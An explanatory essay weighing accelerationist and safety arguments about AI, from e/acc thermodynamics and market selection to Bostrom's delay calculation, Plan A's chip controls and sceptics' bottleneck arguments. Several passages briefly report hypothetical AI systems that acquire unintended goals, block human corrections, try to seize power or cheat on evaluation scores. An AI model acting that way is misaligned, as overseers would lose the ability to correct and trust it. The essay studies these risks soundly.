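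The physicists illustrate this with a particle in the middle of three positions, separated by energy barriers. An outside force makes the left-hand position and its barrier rise and fall together, so the climb back to the middle is always the same from either side. If the barriers are 20 kT high, then when the cycle most favors a hop to the left, that hop releases 10 kT and is about 22,000 times more likely than a hop to the right, which releases nothing. In this example the future with more dissipation is more likely, as e/acc's argument requires. But the physicists had to design the forces so that both hops were equally easy to reverse, which they call a contrivance.

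For a cell or an economy, nobody knows how likely each outcome is to reverse. Perunov and colleagues acknowledge that calculating this would take complete knowledge of how the system moves between its states, in which case "we may as well run a fully-detailed microscopic simulation". They instead suppose that a large system has a huge and diverse set of outcomes that are all equally easy to reach. The most likely of these would be the ones that dissipate most reliably. This conjecture is reasonable for some systems, but it needs testing in each one.

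Physicists describe the result in different ways. The review *Theory of nonequilibrium free energy transduction by molecular machines* (2019) concludes that systems are more likely to follow paths with higher dissipation, which is close to the e/acc reading. In *Thermodynamics and the Origin of Life*, Marsh (2022) reports a referee's warning that a path can be more likely than its reverse without being more likely than completely different paths from the same starting point. Marsh's version is safer, given the other terms in the formula. *Dissipative adaptation in a driven spin-boson model within the path-integral formalism* (2026) still calls dissipative adaptation a hypothesis.

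Heavy dissipation can lead to an outcome that dissipates little energy. A wine glass that resonates with a loud note absorbs energy until it shatters, and the pieces then absorb very little. England wrote in 2015 that the most likely result is sometimes "a pile of broken shards rather than a resonantly vibrating goblet". Marsh also cites a simulation of simple chemistry by England and others, in which the final states absorbed less work than the earlier ones. Verdon and Bayeslord expect matter to capture more and more free energy, but this theory doesn't guarantee that it will.

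### From bacteria to the universe

Verdon and Bayeslord say the same principle explains why life copies itself, because more living things turn free energy into entropy faster, which is "more optimal" thermodynamically. In *Statistical Physics of Self-Replication*, England (2012) instead found a minimum amount of heat that copying must release. The minimum is higher for things that copy themselves faster or last longer. For example, he estimated that an RNA molecule that copies itself in an hour must release at least 7 kilocalories per mole. DNA, which is far more durable, would have to release at least 16 to copy itself that fast, but the reaction supplies only about 10, so DNA could not do it in the same way.

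The fact that an organism must release a minimum amount of heat to reproduce doesn't mean it will tend to release more. Airlines need more fuel for longer flights, but they don't choose routes in order to burn fuel. England calculated that the gut bacterium *E. coli* releases less than three times the minimum heat when it divides, and he found this efficiency remarkable. When food is scarce, natural selection can favour an organism that makes more copies of itself from the same meal over one that wastes energy.

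England's minimum for the heat of copying may also apply less widely than he thought. Kolchinsky (2024), in *Thermodynamic dissipation does not bound replicator growth and decay rates*, extends England's formula from one organism to a population of n. This adds a term, ln n, to the minimum heat per copy. The term grows without limit as the population grows, but the actual heat per copy is finite. Kolchinsky concludes that no organism can both multiply and turn back into its original ingredients at fixed rates per individual. Real organisms usually decay into waste products, by a process separate from copying, so no universal law connects the rates of copying and decay with the heat of copying.

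A more basic problem with e/acc's claim about the whole universe is that England's theory of adaptation describes systems that receive energy from an outside force. *The predictive power of dissipative adaptation* points out that, as far as anyone knows, nothing outside the universe supplies it with energy. A planet in sunlight does receive energy from outside, but Earth would turn sunlight into heat with or without life, and lifeless Mercury receives roughly as much total solar energy as Earth.

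Producing more entropy also doesn't reliably lead to more life. The LessWrong post compares feeding a mass of nutrients to multiplying bacteria with dropping the same mass into a black hole the size of a collapsed star. It calculates that the black hole always produces far more entropy, so if the universe had a "will" to maximise entropy, its matter would best serve that end in black holes.

Verdon could answer that entropy was never the goal. His 2022 text begins with matter that turns free energy into entropy but ends with civilisations that turn it into "utility". In 2026 he spoke of "free energy capture" and of climbing the Kardashev scale, which ranks civilisations by how much energy they use. This aim is more attractive, since a civilisation can use the energy it captures. But a tendency towards entropy, even if it existed, would not be a tendency towards utility, because a process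 such as a forest fire can release energy quickly with little benefit to anyone.

Verdon wants to maximise civilisation's total intelligence rather than its energy use alone. He told Manifold that this intelligence is "the ultimate good", and that it equals the power civilisation uses multiplied by the intelligence it gets from each watt. His company hopes to raise intelligence per watt 10,000-fold. By his formula, a civilisation using ten units of power with computers that efficient would have a thousand times the intelligence of one using a hundred units with today's computers, though it would rank lower on the Kardashev scale.

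### Markets, variety and Fisher's theorem

The comparison between capitalism and intelligence is stronger than the argument from physics. When frost destroys part of the coffee crop, the price rises, drinkers cut back, and growers elsewhere plant more, although hardly any of them know about the frost. The market has solved a problem too complicated for any one of them. Under a purely behavioural definition of intelligence, such as the one Chalmers uses, this gives the comparison some support.

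Markets may solve problems well without directing effort to the problems most worth solving. They respond to what people can pay for, so they may supply a rich person's third house before a poor person's medicine, and they do not account for harm to people outside the deal, such as those living downstream of a factory. Markets also do not consistently maximise energy use, since companies pay engineers to reduce it when fuel is expensive. The case for markets has to rest on what they do for people, which economists can study directly.

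Verdon and Bayeslord think central planners do worse than markets because information gets lost on its way up a hierarchy, officials rely on simple models of a chaotic world, and anyone who corrupts the person at the top controls everything below. They add that a market with many independent companies can survive the failure of any one of them. The economist Friedrich Hayek made much of the argument about lost information in the 1940s, when he argued that no planner could gather the knowledge scattered among millions of people.

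Effective accelerationists also appeal to a theorem of natural selection that the statistician and geneticist Ronald Fisher published in 1930. According to *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, the theorem holds that average fitness changes at a rate proportional to the variance in fitness. In the simplest case, types copy themselves at different fixed rates. The faster types make up a growing share of the population, so the average growth rate rises, at a speed equal to the variance of the growth rates.

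If half of a population grows by 1% a year and the other half by 3%, the average growth rate is 2%, and it rises by about 0.01 percentage points a year. If half shrinks by 6% a year while the other half grows by 10%, the average is still 2%, but it rises by about 0.64 points a year, 64 times as fast. More variety in growth rates speeds up improvement, even though half of the second population is dying out.

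The theorem holds only under certain conditions:

- Offspring must inherit the differences. In species that reproduce sexually, only the part of the variance that comes from the separate, additive effects of genes counts.
- The growth rates must stay the same. If the climate changes, or a type does worse as it becomes common, average fitness can fall while selection is still working. Fisher treated such changes in the environment separately.
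- New variety is not free. Selection uses up variance as the fastest type takes over, and most random mutations with any effect on fitness do harm.
- Fitness means success at making copies. A more infectious virus is fitter in this sense.

Companies meet these conditions poorly. A successful firm can't pass on its talent and timing as reliably as a bacterium passes on its genes, and a firm that dumps its waste in a river may outgrow a cleaner rival. Under Fisher's theorem, variety helps the best copiers spread, but concluding that society benefits requires showing that the firms that spread are the ones that help people.

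In the Manifold interview, Verdon relied less on the theorem than on the simpler argument that many independent attempts explore possibilities no planner would think of. Start-up investors work this way. Most of their companies fail, and a few enormous successes pay for the rest.

Hsu gave Verdon the safety advocates' answer, that they would welcome as much variety as possible provided the risk of something going terribly wrong for humans stayed as low as possible. Verdon replied that this is impossible, because cutting off the extreme outcomes also removes the breakthroughs. His objection holds when nobody can tell in advance which experiments are dangerous, but people often can. Biologists, for example, confine deadly viruses to sealed laboratories without hindering research on ordinary yeast, which they study on an open bench.

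The comparison with start-ups also fails if a single failure could affect everyone. An investor with a hundred companies can lose one and still have ninety-nine. If each of a hundred AI projects had an independent 1% chance of causing a global catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 63%. Such a catastrophe would leave no unaffected population for selection to act on. This example doesn't establish whether any AI project carries such a risk, but Fisher's theorem is no reason to ignore the possibility.

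Verdon said in the 2026 interview that he used to favour "pure decentralization" but now thinks some balance with central control is important. Because little information reaches central authorities, he wants them to make only a few simple decisions, as the US central bank does when it sets an interest rate and leaves the rest to companies. He accepted that AI might need some regulation, but he considered every current proposal badly scoped and preferred no regulation for the time being.

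He now thinks the greatest danger is a large gap in AI power between one company or country and the rest, and he wants open-source models and widely available computers to keep the gap small. This fits badly with his earlier trust in letting the system adapt by itself, because competition sometimes produces a monopoly instead of many strong rivals, and a society that wants to prevent that may have to restrain whoever is winning.

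### Does nature tell people what to do?

Even if every claim about physics and markets were true, those claims would not establish what people ought to do. The philosopher David Hume observed in the eighteenth century that writers on morals often move from statements about what is to statements about what ought to be without explaining how. A reader commenting on *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* made the same objection by describing a doctor who could treat your mother's cancer but refuses because the "will of the universe" is that her body should return its nutrients to the soil. The doctor may be right about the nutrients, but that is no reason to let her die.

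Verdon answered in 2026 that physics offers a better measure of good than happiness does. He argued that pleasure and pain are only the brain's rough estimates of whether a person will survive and pass on genes or ideas, so maximising survival itself makes more sense. His account may explain why animals evolved to feel pain, but it doesn't show that pain matters only as a warning. Nurses, for example, have good reason to relieve a dying patient's pain even though it no longer protects the patient from anything.

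Measuring good by captured energy also leads to conclusions that Verdon would dislike. By that measure, a pattern that did nothing but copy itself until it had taken nearly all the available energy would do as well as a civilisation full of scientists, musicians and friends. The LessWrong post raises a similar possibility, that the best self-replicator might be a "mindless paperclipper", a machine that fills the universe with something pointless.

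Verdon could reply that a uniform pattern would adapt badly and die out. He and Bayeslord also claimed in 2022 that unconscious "zombie" intelligences would lose to conscious ones, but they gave no evidence, and bacteria have thrived for billions of years without any sign of consciousness. The reply also predicts only that the pattern would fail, without addressing whether its success would be good.

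His reaction to a different future suggests that he has other values. When asked what would happen if the "doomers" won, he described a world government that uses a single AI to control what everyone thinks. He said, "I would rather die than let that outcome happen", and called it "no way to live" as well as bad for progress. Most people would agree, regardless of how much energy the government captured.

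Another e/acc answer is that resistance is futile because those who slow down will lose out to those who don't. Verdon's slogan is "accelerate or die", and he told Hsu, "You don't actually have the power to stop progress". Vinge made a similar argument about countries that forbid AI, and it is a serious objection to any one country stopping alone. But it is a prediction about what will happen, and doesn't show that the result would be good. If every fishing fleet will overfish unless the others stop, each captain may have to keep fishing, but the empty sea is still a bad result, and foreseeing it gives the captains a reason to seek an enforceable agreement.

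The claim that trying to stop progress is futile also conflicts with the movement's account of itself. If nobody can stop progress, e/acc has no need to promote it. But Verdon says he set out to prevent the over-regulation of AI, that things would have gone badly if nobody had done so, and that the world is "way more steerable than you think". The idea of hyperstition likewise depends on beliefs changing the future. Verdon might mean that people can delay progress or make it more painful but never end it. That position is consistent, but it means people have some choice over the pace, which is what safety advocates and accelerationists are arguing about.

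An e/acc supporter can repair the argument by stating a value openly. Verdon calls living, thinking matter "extremely rare" and "extremely precious", and many people with no interest in thermodynamics would agree. He adds that a civilisation that stops developing will one day meet an asteroid it can't deflect. Anyone who wants intelligent life to last then has a reason to want better technology, whether or not the universe has a will. The same value would give people a reason to slow AI down if rushed AI were more likely than an asteroid to destroy them.

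## The cost of delay and the case for slowing down

Most people who want AI quickly say that technology has usually made life better, that people are dying of diseases AI could help cure, and that holding back would hand power to China or to a few big companies. They don't argue from thermodynamics. Safety advocates reply that a mistake with superintelligence could kill everyone, leaving nobody to learn from it. Both sides are worried about deaths, so simple arithmetic can show where they disagree.

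### Andreessen's case for speed

Marc Andreessen set out the best-known case in two 2023 essays. In *Why AI Will Save the World*, which his investment firm a16z published in June, he argues that intelligence improves almost everything people care about, from health to science, and that AI will give everyone more of it. He points out that electric lighting, cars, radio and the internet all set off panics. He concedes that many technologies have done harm, so a panic doesn't prove there is nothing to fear.

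Andreessen thinks the fear of mass unemployment rests on an old mistake, the belief that there is only a fixed amount of work to share out. When machines make shirts cheaper, shoppers have money left over for other things, and somebody has to produce those. He also doesn't expect the owners of AI to keep the gains, because they can earn more by selling the technology to eight billion people than by hoarding it. *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (Andreessen, 2023) cites the economist William Nordhaus's estimate that the creators of a technology capture only about 2% of the value it produces.

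In the manifesto, published that October, Andreessen calls deaths that AI could have prevented "a form of murder". His example of deadly caution is nuclear power. In 1973 President Nixon called for 1,000 American reactors by 2000, but the country never built them. Andreessen blames the precautionary principle, roughly the idea that a new technology should wait until its makers can show it is safe. Power companies burned coal and gas instead, and coal smoke kills people every year, so avoiding one danger can expose people to another.

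Fortune (2023) responded by asking whether anyone seriously wanted to slow AI in science and medicine, and by asking about the lives AI might end. Andreessen has a fair answer to the first question. Safety advocates rarely object to specialised programs, such as those that predict protein shapes. But a cure also needs trials, factories and hospitals, so the AI that would speed up medicine most is probably a general-purpose system that can do many kinds of skilled work. Safety advocates fear such systems most, so slowing them would probably delay some cures.

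Andreessen compares the dispute over regulation to Prohibition. Baptists supported the American ban on alcohol for moral reasons, while bootleggers made money from it. He thinks sincere safety advocates are today's Baptists and companies seeking protection from competitors are today's bootleggers. After the 2008 financial crisis, he writes, Congress passed a law meant to deal with banks that were "too big to fail", and those banks grew much larger. His argument is a good reason to write rules that small companies can afford to follow, or to exempt them, but it doesn't show whether the danger is real. Andreessen accepts that he has to answer the Baptists' arguments as well as question their motives.

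Andreessen takes two risks seriously. One is that criminals and terrorists will use AI, which he would counter with existing laws and AI built for defence. The other is that China will dominate the technology and spread its methods of population control, so he wants the West to develop AI as fast as it can. His argument about China depends on the assumption that whoever builds the most powerful AI will control it, which he accepts because he thinks AI can't have goals of its own. If he is wrong about that, the outcome could be as bad if the West builds it first as if China does.

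The start-up Mechanize, which Tamay Besiroglu, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett founded in 2025, has put the case for speed into practice by building simulated workplaces where AI systems can learn to do people's jobs. Tech Newsday's *San Francisco Firm Says It Out Loud* (2025) quotes Besiroglu as wanting "a fully automated economy" and wanting it "as fast as possible". All three founders came from Epoch AI, a research group that studies the effects of AI, and Fortune reports that the head of the campaign group PauseAI US called Besiroglu a traitor. Zvi Mowshowitz disagreed with the founders but was more understanding. He wrote in *You Better Mechanize* that their decision made sense if, as they believed, human-level AI was still fairly far off and its problems would be easy to solve.

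### Why the first attempt may have to work

Andreessen writes that AI will no more come alive than a toaster will. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, think the danger doesn't depend on AI being alive. In their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that a superintelligence built with anything like current methods would kill everyone on Earth. Kraus (2025) reviews their reasoning in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*.

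The case for slowing down begins with how engineers make AI systems. They use a training process that adjusts billions of numbers until the system performs well, whereas programmers write out the behaviour of ordinary software line by line. Nobody can tell from the numbers how the system will behave in a new situation. Training a system to succeed also makes it act as if it wants things. A chess program, for example, guards its queen and sets traps as if it wants to win, whether or not it feels anything.

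An AI system may develop goals its makers never intended. Evolution favoured people who survived and had children, yet people crave ice cream and crisps. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a superintelligence to have similarly unexpected goals and little reason to keep humans alive while pursuing them. They compare humans fighting it to cavalry from 1825 charging a modern army.

Engineers normally make things safe by watching them fail and fixing the fault. An AI too weak to overpower humanity can fail without disaster, but the first one that could overpower humanity has to be safe already. *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* compares this to sending a probe to another planet. In 1982, engineers sent new software to the Viking 1 lander on Mars to help its ageing battery. The update accidentally overwrote the instructions for pointing the antenna, so NASA could not send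 a correction and lost the lander for good. A plan to correct a misbehaving AI could fail in the same way if the AI learned to block corrections.

*On "first critical tries" in AI alignment* is more hopeful. Researchers can learn from smaller failures, for example by catching an AI that tries to seize power and fails. People have also done hard things on the first attempt, such as landing on the Moon, after practising in less dangerous conditions. Kraus adds that evolution had no engineers who could pause it, run tests and make changes, and that AI systems may help researchers solve alignment.

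Yudkowsky and Soares reply that an AI weak enough to test safely differs too much from one that could kill everyone for lessons from the first to apply to the second. Kraus thinks they haven't shown why the break should be so sharp. If abilities grow gradually, each generation of AI will resemble the one before, and most lessons should carry over. But researchers would still need time to learn those lessons before the next generation arrives, so a slower pace could help even if Yudkowsky and Soares are wrong about the break.

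They go much further than calling for a slower pace, proposing an international treaty to monitor most of the world's advanced AI chips and shut down any research that could lead to superintelligence. Yudkowsky once told a journalist that he had a 99.5% chance of being killed by AI. Kraus finds that confidence premature, but writes that even a "small" chance of extinction may be too high.

### How much safety must a delay buy?

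If AI would save 30 million lives a year once it arrived, a ten-year delay would lead to 300 million deaths that AI would have prevented. Thirty million is about half of the world's yearly deaths, which Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, puts at 170,000 a day, or 62 million a year. If AI killed everyone, 8.3 billion people would die. The delay therefore saves lives on average if it lowers the risk of extinction by more than about 3.6 percentage points (300 million divided by 8.3 billion).

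For example, a delay that cut the risk from 10% to 5% would save an average of 415 million lives and cost 300 million. If it cut the risk only to 8%, it would save 166 million and still cost 300 million. (The threshold is slightly lower if a large risk remains after the delay, because AI can't save people it has killed.)

The result depends heavily on the assumptions. If AI could prevent all 62 million deaths a year, a ten-year delay would have to lower the risk by about 7.5 percentage points. If trials and hospitals still took time, and AI saved only 5 million lives a year in the first decade, 0.6 points would be enough. If AI could save 30 million lives a year, a one-year delay would have to lower the risk by only 0.36 points. Someone can therefore support a short pause that makes AI much safer while opposing a long one that barely reduces the risk.

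Counting lives also treats the death of a 90-year-old the same as the death of a child. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher known for his earlier work on the danger of human extinction, counts years of life instead. He supposes that people now alive have an average of 40 years left, and that a successful superintelligence would end ageing and give them 1,400. On these assumptions, launching it increases the average person's expected remaining life unless the chance that it kills everyone is above about 97%, because a 3% chance of 1,400 years equals about 40 expected years. Bostrom compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal disease.

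A patient can also wait for a better surgeon. Bostrom adds this to the model by letting safety work reduce the risk each year, and finds the delay that gives people the most years of life:

best delay = (1/r) × ln[p(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)]

Here p is the risk if people launch today and r is how fast safety work shrinks it. The yearly chance of dying is m₀ before superintelligence, which Bostrom sets at 1 in 40, and m₁ afterwards, which he sets at 1 in 1,400. If the number in the square brackets is 1 or less, people should launch at once. The formula gives these results:

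| Risk today | Risk falls 1% a year | Falls 10% a year | Falls 50% a year | Falls 90% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | launch now | launch now | 7 months | 8 months |
| 20% | launch now | 8 months | 2.6 years | 1.3 years |
| 50% | launch now | 9.4 years | 3.9 years | 1.7 years |

A long delay makes the most sense when safety work moves at a moderate pace. Delay achieves little if the work is very slow, and a short delay is enough if it is very fast.

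These short delays depend partly on a simplification. Bostrom's 1-in-40 chance of dying each year fits an average of 40 years left to live, but the actual death rate is lower at first because most people alive today are not old. The 62 million deaths a year are about 0.75% of the population, less than a third of Bostrom's figure. With that rate in the formula, the best delay for a 20% risk that falls 10% a year rises from eight months to about eleven years. The true best delay would be somewhat shorter, because people now alive will die at a higher rate as they age, but the model greatly overstates how many would die during a short wait.

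Bostrom also notes that few people would accept a coin flip between doubling their remaining years and dying immediately. When he allows for this, the best delays become longer, though usually not by much. He expects safety research to go fastest just after human-level AI exists, when researchers can study the real system. His advice, "swift to harbor, slow to berth," means developing the AI quickly, then perhaps pausing for months or a few years before using it fully.

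In *Full speed ahead!*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström calls this position abhorrent. He doubts that most people would accept even a 1% chance of everyone dying in 2030 in exchange for living to 1,000, and thinks a solid majority of the world's population should consent before anyone builds superintelligence. Bostrom's calculation of how long people would live doesn't account for whether they would agree to the gamble.

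### Future generations and doubts about delay

Häggström's other main objection is that Bostrom counts only people who are alive now. Bostrom says so openly and leaves future generations for later work. Extinction would also prevent everyone who might have lived afterwards, and including them lowers the threshold dramatically:

| Who counts | Lives lost through extinction | Risk a ten-year delay must remove |
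|---|---|---|
| People now alive | 8.3 billion | 3.6 percentage points |
| They and 100 billion future people | 108.3 billion | 0.28 points |
| A future of 10 million billion people | 10¹⁶ | 0.000003 points |

The last row follows from Bostrom's 2013 claim, quoted by Häggström, that reducing extinction risk by a millionth of a percentage point is worth at least a hundred million lives. If that is right, almost any delay that makes AI safer is worthwhile, however much it harms people alive today.

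In 2026 some defenders of speed argued against giving the far future this much weight. They said experts can't agree on what a housing policy will do over twenty years, so nobody should accept certain deaths now for the sake of effects over billions of years. This is a good objection to most long-range forecasts, but the effects of extinction are unusually predictable, because if everyone dies this century, there will be no people in the year 3000.

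They also argued that AI differs from an asteroid, which could leave a dead planet, because an AI that killed humanity might survive and build a civilisation of its own. Whether that would make up for any of the loss depends on whether machines can be conscious and whether their lives would be worth having. Even if it made up for all the lost future generations, 8.3 billion people would still have died, and the 3.6-point threshold would still apply.

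A more damaging objection is that delay may not reduce the risk at all. In that case, no number of future people can justify it, because it would make none of them safer. If delay increases the risk, counting future generations becomes an overwhelming argument for speed. Suppose a ten-year delay is equally likely to cut the risk by ten percentage points or raise it by four. The average reduction is three points, which is too little to justify the delay if only people now alive count, but far more than enough if future generations count too.

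Critics of delay point out that aircraft, lifts and anaesthetics became safer because people used them widely, found the faults and fixed them. A pause would interrupt that process. Bostrom lists other ways a pause could backfire. Research could move to secret or military projects, and chips could keep improving during the pause, causing a sudden jump in AI ability when it ended. A temporary ban might also become permanent.

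The history of aircraft is less reassuring if an AI disaster could leave no one able to learn from it, as investigators learn from plane crashes. But the doubters are right that a pause alone doesn't make AI safer. Researchers have to make progress on safety during the pause, and governments have to stop others from racing ahead.

### Defensive technology first

Vitalik Buterin proposed d/acc as a way to reduce the danger without slowing most technology. He introduced it in his essay *My techno-optimism* in November 2023, a month after Andreessen's manifesto. He shares Andreessen's enthusiasm for technology in general but thinks AI deserves special care because it could become a new kind of mind that surpasses people.

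He would speed up inventions that make it easier to protect people than to attack them, such as air filters and faster vaccines against pandemics, software that is harder to hack, and tools that help people check claims online. He argues that when people can protect themselves, they have less need for a powerful ruler to protect them. One of his examples is Switzerland, whose mountains make it easier to defend than to invade.

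Andreessen also wants defensive AI, but Buterin cares about the order in which inventions arrive. A vaccine that arrives two years before a new engineered virus could save millions of people who would die if the vaccine came two years after the virus. In the calculation above, d/acc would lower the risk without delaying cures. Its weakness is that many tools help both attackers and defenders. An AI that finds flaws in software can help a company repair them or a criminal exploit them. Better filters and vaccines also may not stop a superintelligence that can invent an attack nobody prepared for.

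In a follow-up essay in January 2025, Buterin therefore also suggested that governments could require controls in AI hardware that would let them, in an emergency, cut the world's available computing power by 90–99% for a year or two.

### Plan A

The AI Futures Project, a non-profit forecasting group, would slow AI for longer. In its scenario *AI 2040: Plan A*, published in July 2026, the United States and China act to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The group's *AI 2040* announcement calls the plan a recommendation, not a prediction. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the researchers think people can slow superintelligence down until the world is ready, but can't prevent it. Plan A sets out how research should continue, whereas Yudkowsky and Soares want it to stop.

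The blogger Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the plan's text, explains it in *Introducing Plan A* (2026):

1. The United States and China take joint control of the supply of new AI chips and trace the existing ones. The group estimates that they could find 98.5% of them.
2. They move the chips to licensed data centres, where each country can inspect what the other is doing.
3. In the early 2030s they raise a shared limit on AI ability step by step, and companies go on training and selling AI below it.
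4. In the mid-2030s they pause at the level of the most brilliant humans. They confine and monitor these systems while using vast numbers of them to work on alignment, medicine and other problems.
5. Around 2040, once researchers are very confident that AI is aligned, governments let it guard against coups and nuclear war, and it goes on to develop superintelligence.

Andreessen argued in 2023 that only a totalitarian state could stop AI from spreading, because it is only "math and code". Plan A relies on the fact that the most powerful systems also need enormous numbers of chips, which only a few factories can make. That makes control more practical than he suggested, although it would still require extensive surveillance of data centres.

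The control would also weaken with time, so the plan would work only for a limited period. Chips and training methods keep improving, and a university laboratory may eventually be able to train a dangerous system. China or the United States might have hidden the missing 1.5% of chips, which the group calculates could produce an intelligence explosion after somewhat more than a decade. Alexander adds that agreements between rivals rarely last. Russia suspended its last nuclear arms treaty with the United States in 2023, and the treaty expired in 2026.

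Alexander expects accelerationists to complain about the delay, but thinks Plan A would give them more than they ask for. In the scenario, AI short of superintelligence cures cancer by 2035, and the economy more than doubles in some years. If such AI saved 20 million of the 30 million people a year during the delay, a ten-year wait would mean 100 million deaths instead of 300 million, and would need to reduce risk by only 1.2 percentage points to break even.

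These benefits depend on AI becoming extremely powerful within a decade, and Alexander accepts that if AI leads only to modest inventions in the 2040s, he is "wrong about everything". The plan also depends on politics. It is meant to portray China's behavior realistically, but it assumes that the United States will make only good choices. One reader of the announcement replied that a government frightened enough to sign such a deal would probably take over the AI companies too. Inspectors can reveal that a country is cheating or that an AI is unsafe, but leaders who want to go faster would still have to act on the warning.

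## The case that AI will change the world more slowly

The world would not need Plan A if AI were going to improve slowly anyway. Some sceptics expect slow progress because of the nature of intelligence. Others think that even a brilliant machine would have to wait for experiments, customers and laws.

### Is intelligence one thing?

An intelligence explosion requires some ability that machines can keep improving. The psychologist Steven Pinker thinks it is a mistake to imagine intelligence as a single quantity that rises from animals to dull people, to clever people, and on to machines without limit. He argues that any intelligent system is "good at solving some problems but not others", in a passage quoted in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* (Alexander, 2026). A pocket calculator, for example, does long division better than any person but can't plan a lunch. In *Will We All Go Together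 When We Go?*, Pinker (2026) recalls that he was already sceptical of AI disaster scenarios in his 2018 book *Enlightenment Now*.

Chollet, the AI researcher who created the programming tool Keras, went further in his 2017 essay *The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion*, denying that general intelligence exists. He thought the human brain was so specialised for human life that it might not survive more than a few days in an octopus's body. He also cited the "no free lunch" theorem, which shows that no problem-solving method beats random guessing on average across all possible problems.

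Yudkowsky answered him in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), arguing that the theorem is true but that most of the "possible problems" it averages over come from worlds without patterns. Suppose a coin has landed heads a thousand times in a row. If every sequence of heads and tails were equally likely, tails would still be as good a bet as heads. In the real world the coin is almost certainly biased, and anyone who notices can win money by betting on heads.

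Some methods also notice more patterns than others. A rule that always gives heads a 73% chance works well for one particular coin. Laplace's rule of succession can learn about any biased coin. After M heads and N tails, it gives the next toss this chance of being heads:

(M + 1) / (M + N + 2)

After four heads and no tails, for instance, Laplace's rule gives a 5/6 chance of heads on the next flip. But it never accounts for the pattern in heads, tails, heads, tails, which a person soon sees. A person is therefore a more general predictor than Laplace's rule, which is more general than a fixed prediction of 73%, although none of the three would predict best in every possible world. Yudkowsky also thinks people at a control panel could learn to steer an octopus-like robot, just as they learned to fly aeroplanes.

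Chollet also argued that most human intelligence lies outside the brain. In a summary quoted in Crivello's *Heroes on the Shoulders of Giants*, he says people's environment limits their intelligence more than their brains do. His evidence included children who grew up in the wild and never learned to speak. Yudkowsky replied that children have nearly always had other people around, so there was no evolutionary pressure for a brain that could develop alone. The evidence therefore doesn't show that such a mind is impossible. Engineers can also give a machine much of human culture in stored form.

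Alexander's reply to Pinker relies on the ordinary meaning of intelligence, not a theory of it. In that sense, OpenAI's GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3. He expects GPT-9 to be more intelligent still, and some model eventually to surpass people. He also points out that people who do well on one kind of mental test usually do well on others, a pattern that psychologists call *g* and that underlies IQ tests. Researchers have found similar patterns in rats and primates, and across animal species. Across generations of AI models, the best translators are also the best at writing sonnets and forecasting political events, often without special training in those skills.

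These correlations are good evidence that not every skill has to be built separately, but they do not show that all skills improve at the same rate. Countries with good hospitals tend to have good roads, because wealth pays for both, but a rich country can still have terrible trains. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) similarly writes that GPT-6 does basically everything better than GPT-3 and can solve some of the most famous problems in mathematics, but can't replace his video editor.

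Alexander accepts that progress will level off eventually, but he sees no compelling reason for it to stop at any particular point, such as just below human ability. Some tasks, however, limit how well anyone can do. Nobody can call a fair coin correctly more than half the time, however intelligent they are. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) say they think forecasting elections is a little like this, because trained teams with simple software already predict nearly as well as the available data allow. They predict that AI will not meaningfully beat such teams at forecasting world events, or trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests.

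Alexander objected that people did not evolve to make the best possible forecasts. Narayanan and Kapoor answered that biology doesn't fix human ability, since people can also use polls, computers and AI. Their answer is fair, but it doesn't establish how close the best teams are to the limit of forecasting accuracy, which only a contest between people and machines can show.

### Knowledge needs experiments

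Pinker's other main argument is that people and machines can learn about the world only through observation and experiment. To find out whether a drug prevents heart attacks over five years, doctors have to give it to patients and wait five years. (The Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen made a related argument in 2011, which he called the "complexity brake".)

A better thinker can often manage with fewer experiments. Suppose that one of 1,024 recipes for a battery works, and that each test takes a month. Testing the recipes one by one would take about 43 years on average. If cleverly designed tests could each rule out half the remaining recipes, the search would take ten tests, or ten months. With 1,024 laboratories working at once, it would take one month. But going any faster would require a shorter test or an accurate simulation of the battery.

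Simulation has worked very well in some fields. In 2017 the program AlphaGo Zero learned the board game Go by playing against itself, and after three days it was far better than any human. Yudkowsky uses this example to argue that a machine need not depend on knowledge people have already collected. But a simulated game of Go is as real as a game on a board because programmers know all the rules, and nobody has such a complete set of rules for the human body.

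Experiments therefore slow AI down more in some subjects than in others. Mathematicians can check a proof without a laboratory, whereas medical researchers may have to wait years for a result. AI research lies in between, since its experiments run on computers but can still take months. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) expects machines to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and superintelligence by 2030. One reason is that computers can score much of the work automatically, for example by measuring how well a model predicts text it has never seen.

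Cindy Wu, a critic on X, replied that the hard part is choosing a score that AI systems can't raise by cheating. Patel answered that real advances usually show up on many measures. Engineers invented the transformer, the design behind today's chatbots, for translation, but it also worked well for generating text and images.

Patel also suggests giving an AI only texts from before 1700 and seeing how quickly it works out general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity. This would be an impressive test of reasoning, but it also supports Pinker's point. In 1700 astronomers had not yet noticed the small drift in Mercury's orbit that Einstein's theory can explain and Newton's can't. An AI might think of Einstein's theory, but it would have little evidence to prefer it to the alternatives until astronomers made better observations.

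### The slowest step sets the pace

Chollet accepts that a machine can help to improve itself. In AI Podcast Clips' *François Chollet*, he says the usual result is not an explosion, because when one part of a system improves, another part becomes the bottleneck. A formula known as Amdahl's law, after the computer engineer Gene Amdahl, shows how much this matters:

overall speed-up = 1 / [(1 − p) + p/s]

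Here p is the share of the original time spent on work AI can do, and s is how many times faster AI does that work. Suppose a research project takes 100 weeks, with people spending 90 thinking and programming and 10 waiting for experiments. If AI does the 90 weeks of work instantly, the project still takes 10 weeks, so it is only ten times faster.

| Share of time automated | AI works 10 times faster | AI works 100 times faster | AI works infinitely fast |
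|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 times | 2 times | 2 times |
| 90% | 5.3 times | 9.2 times | 10 times |
| 99% | 9.2 times | 50 times | 100 times |

A singularitarian can reply that a tenfold speedup is already extraordinary. A fixed bottleneck, like the training delays in Ord's argument, rules out a runaway process but not a very fast one.

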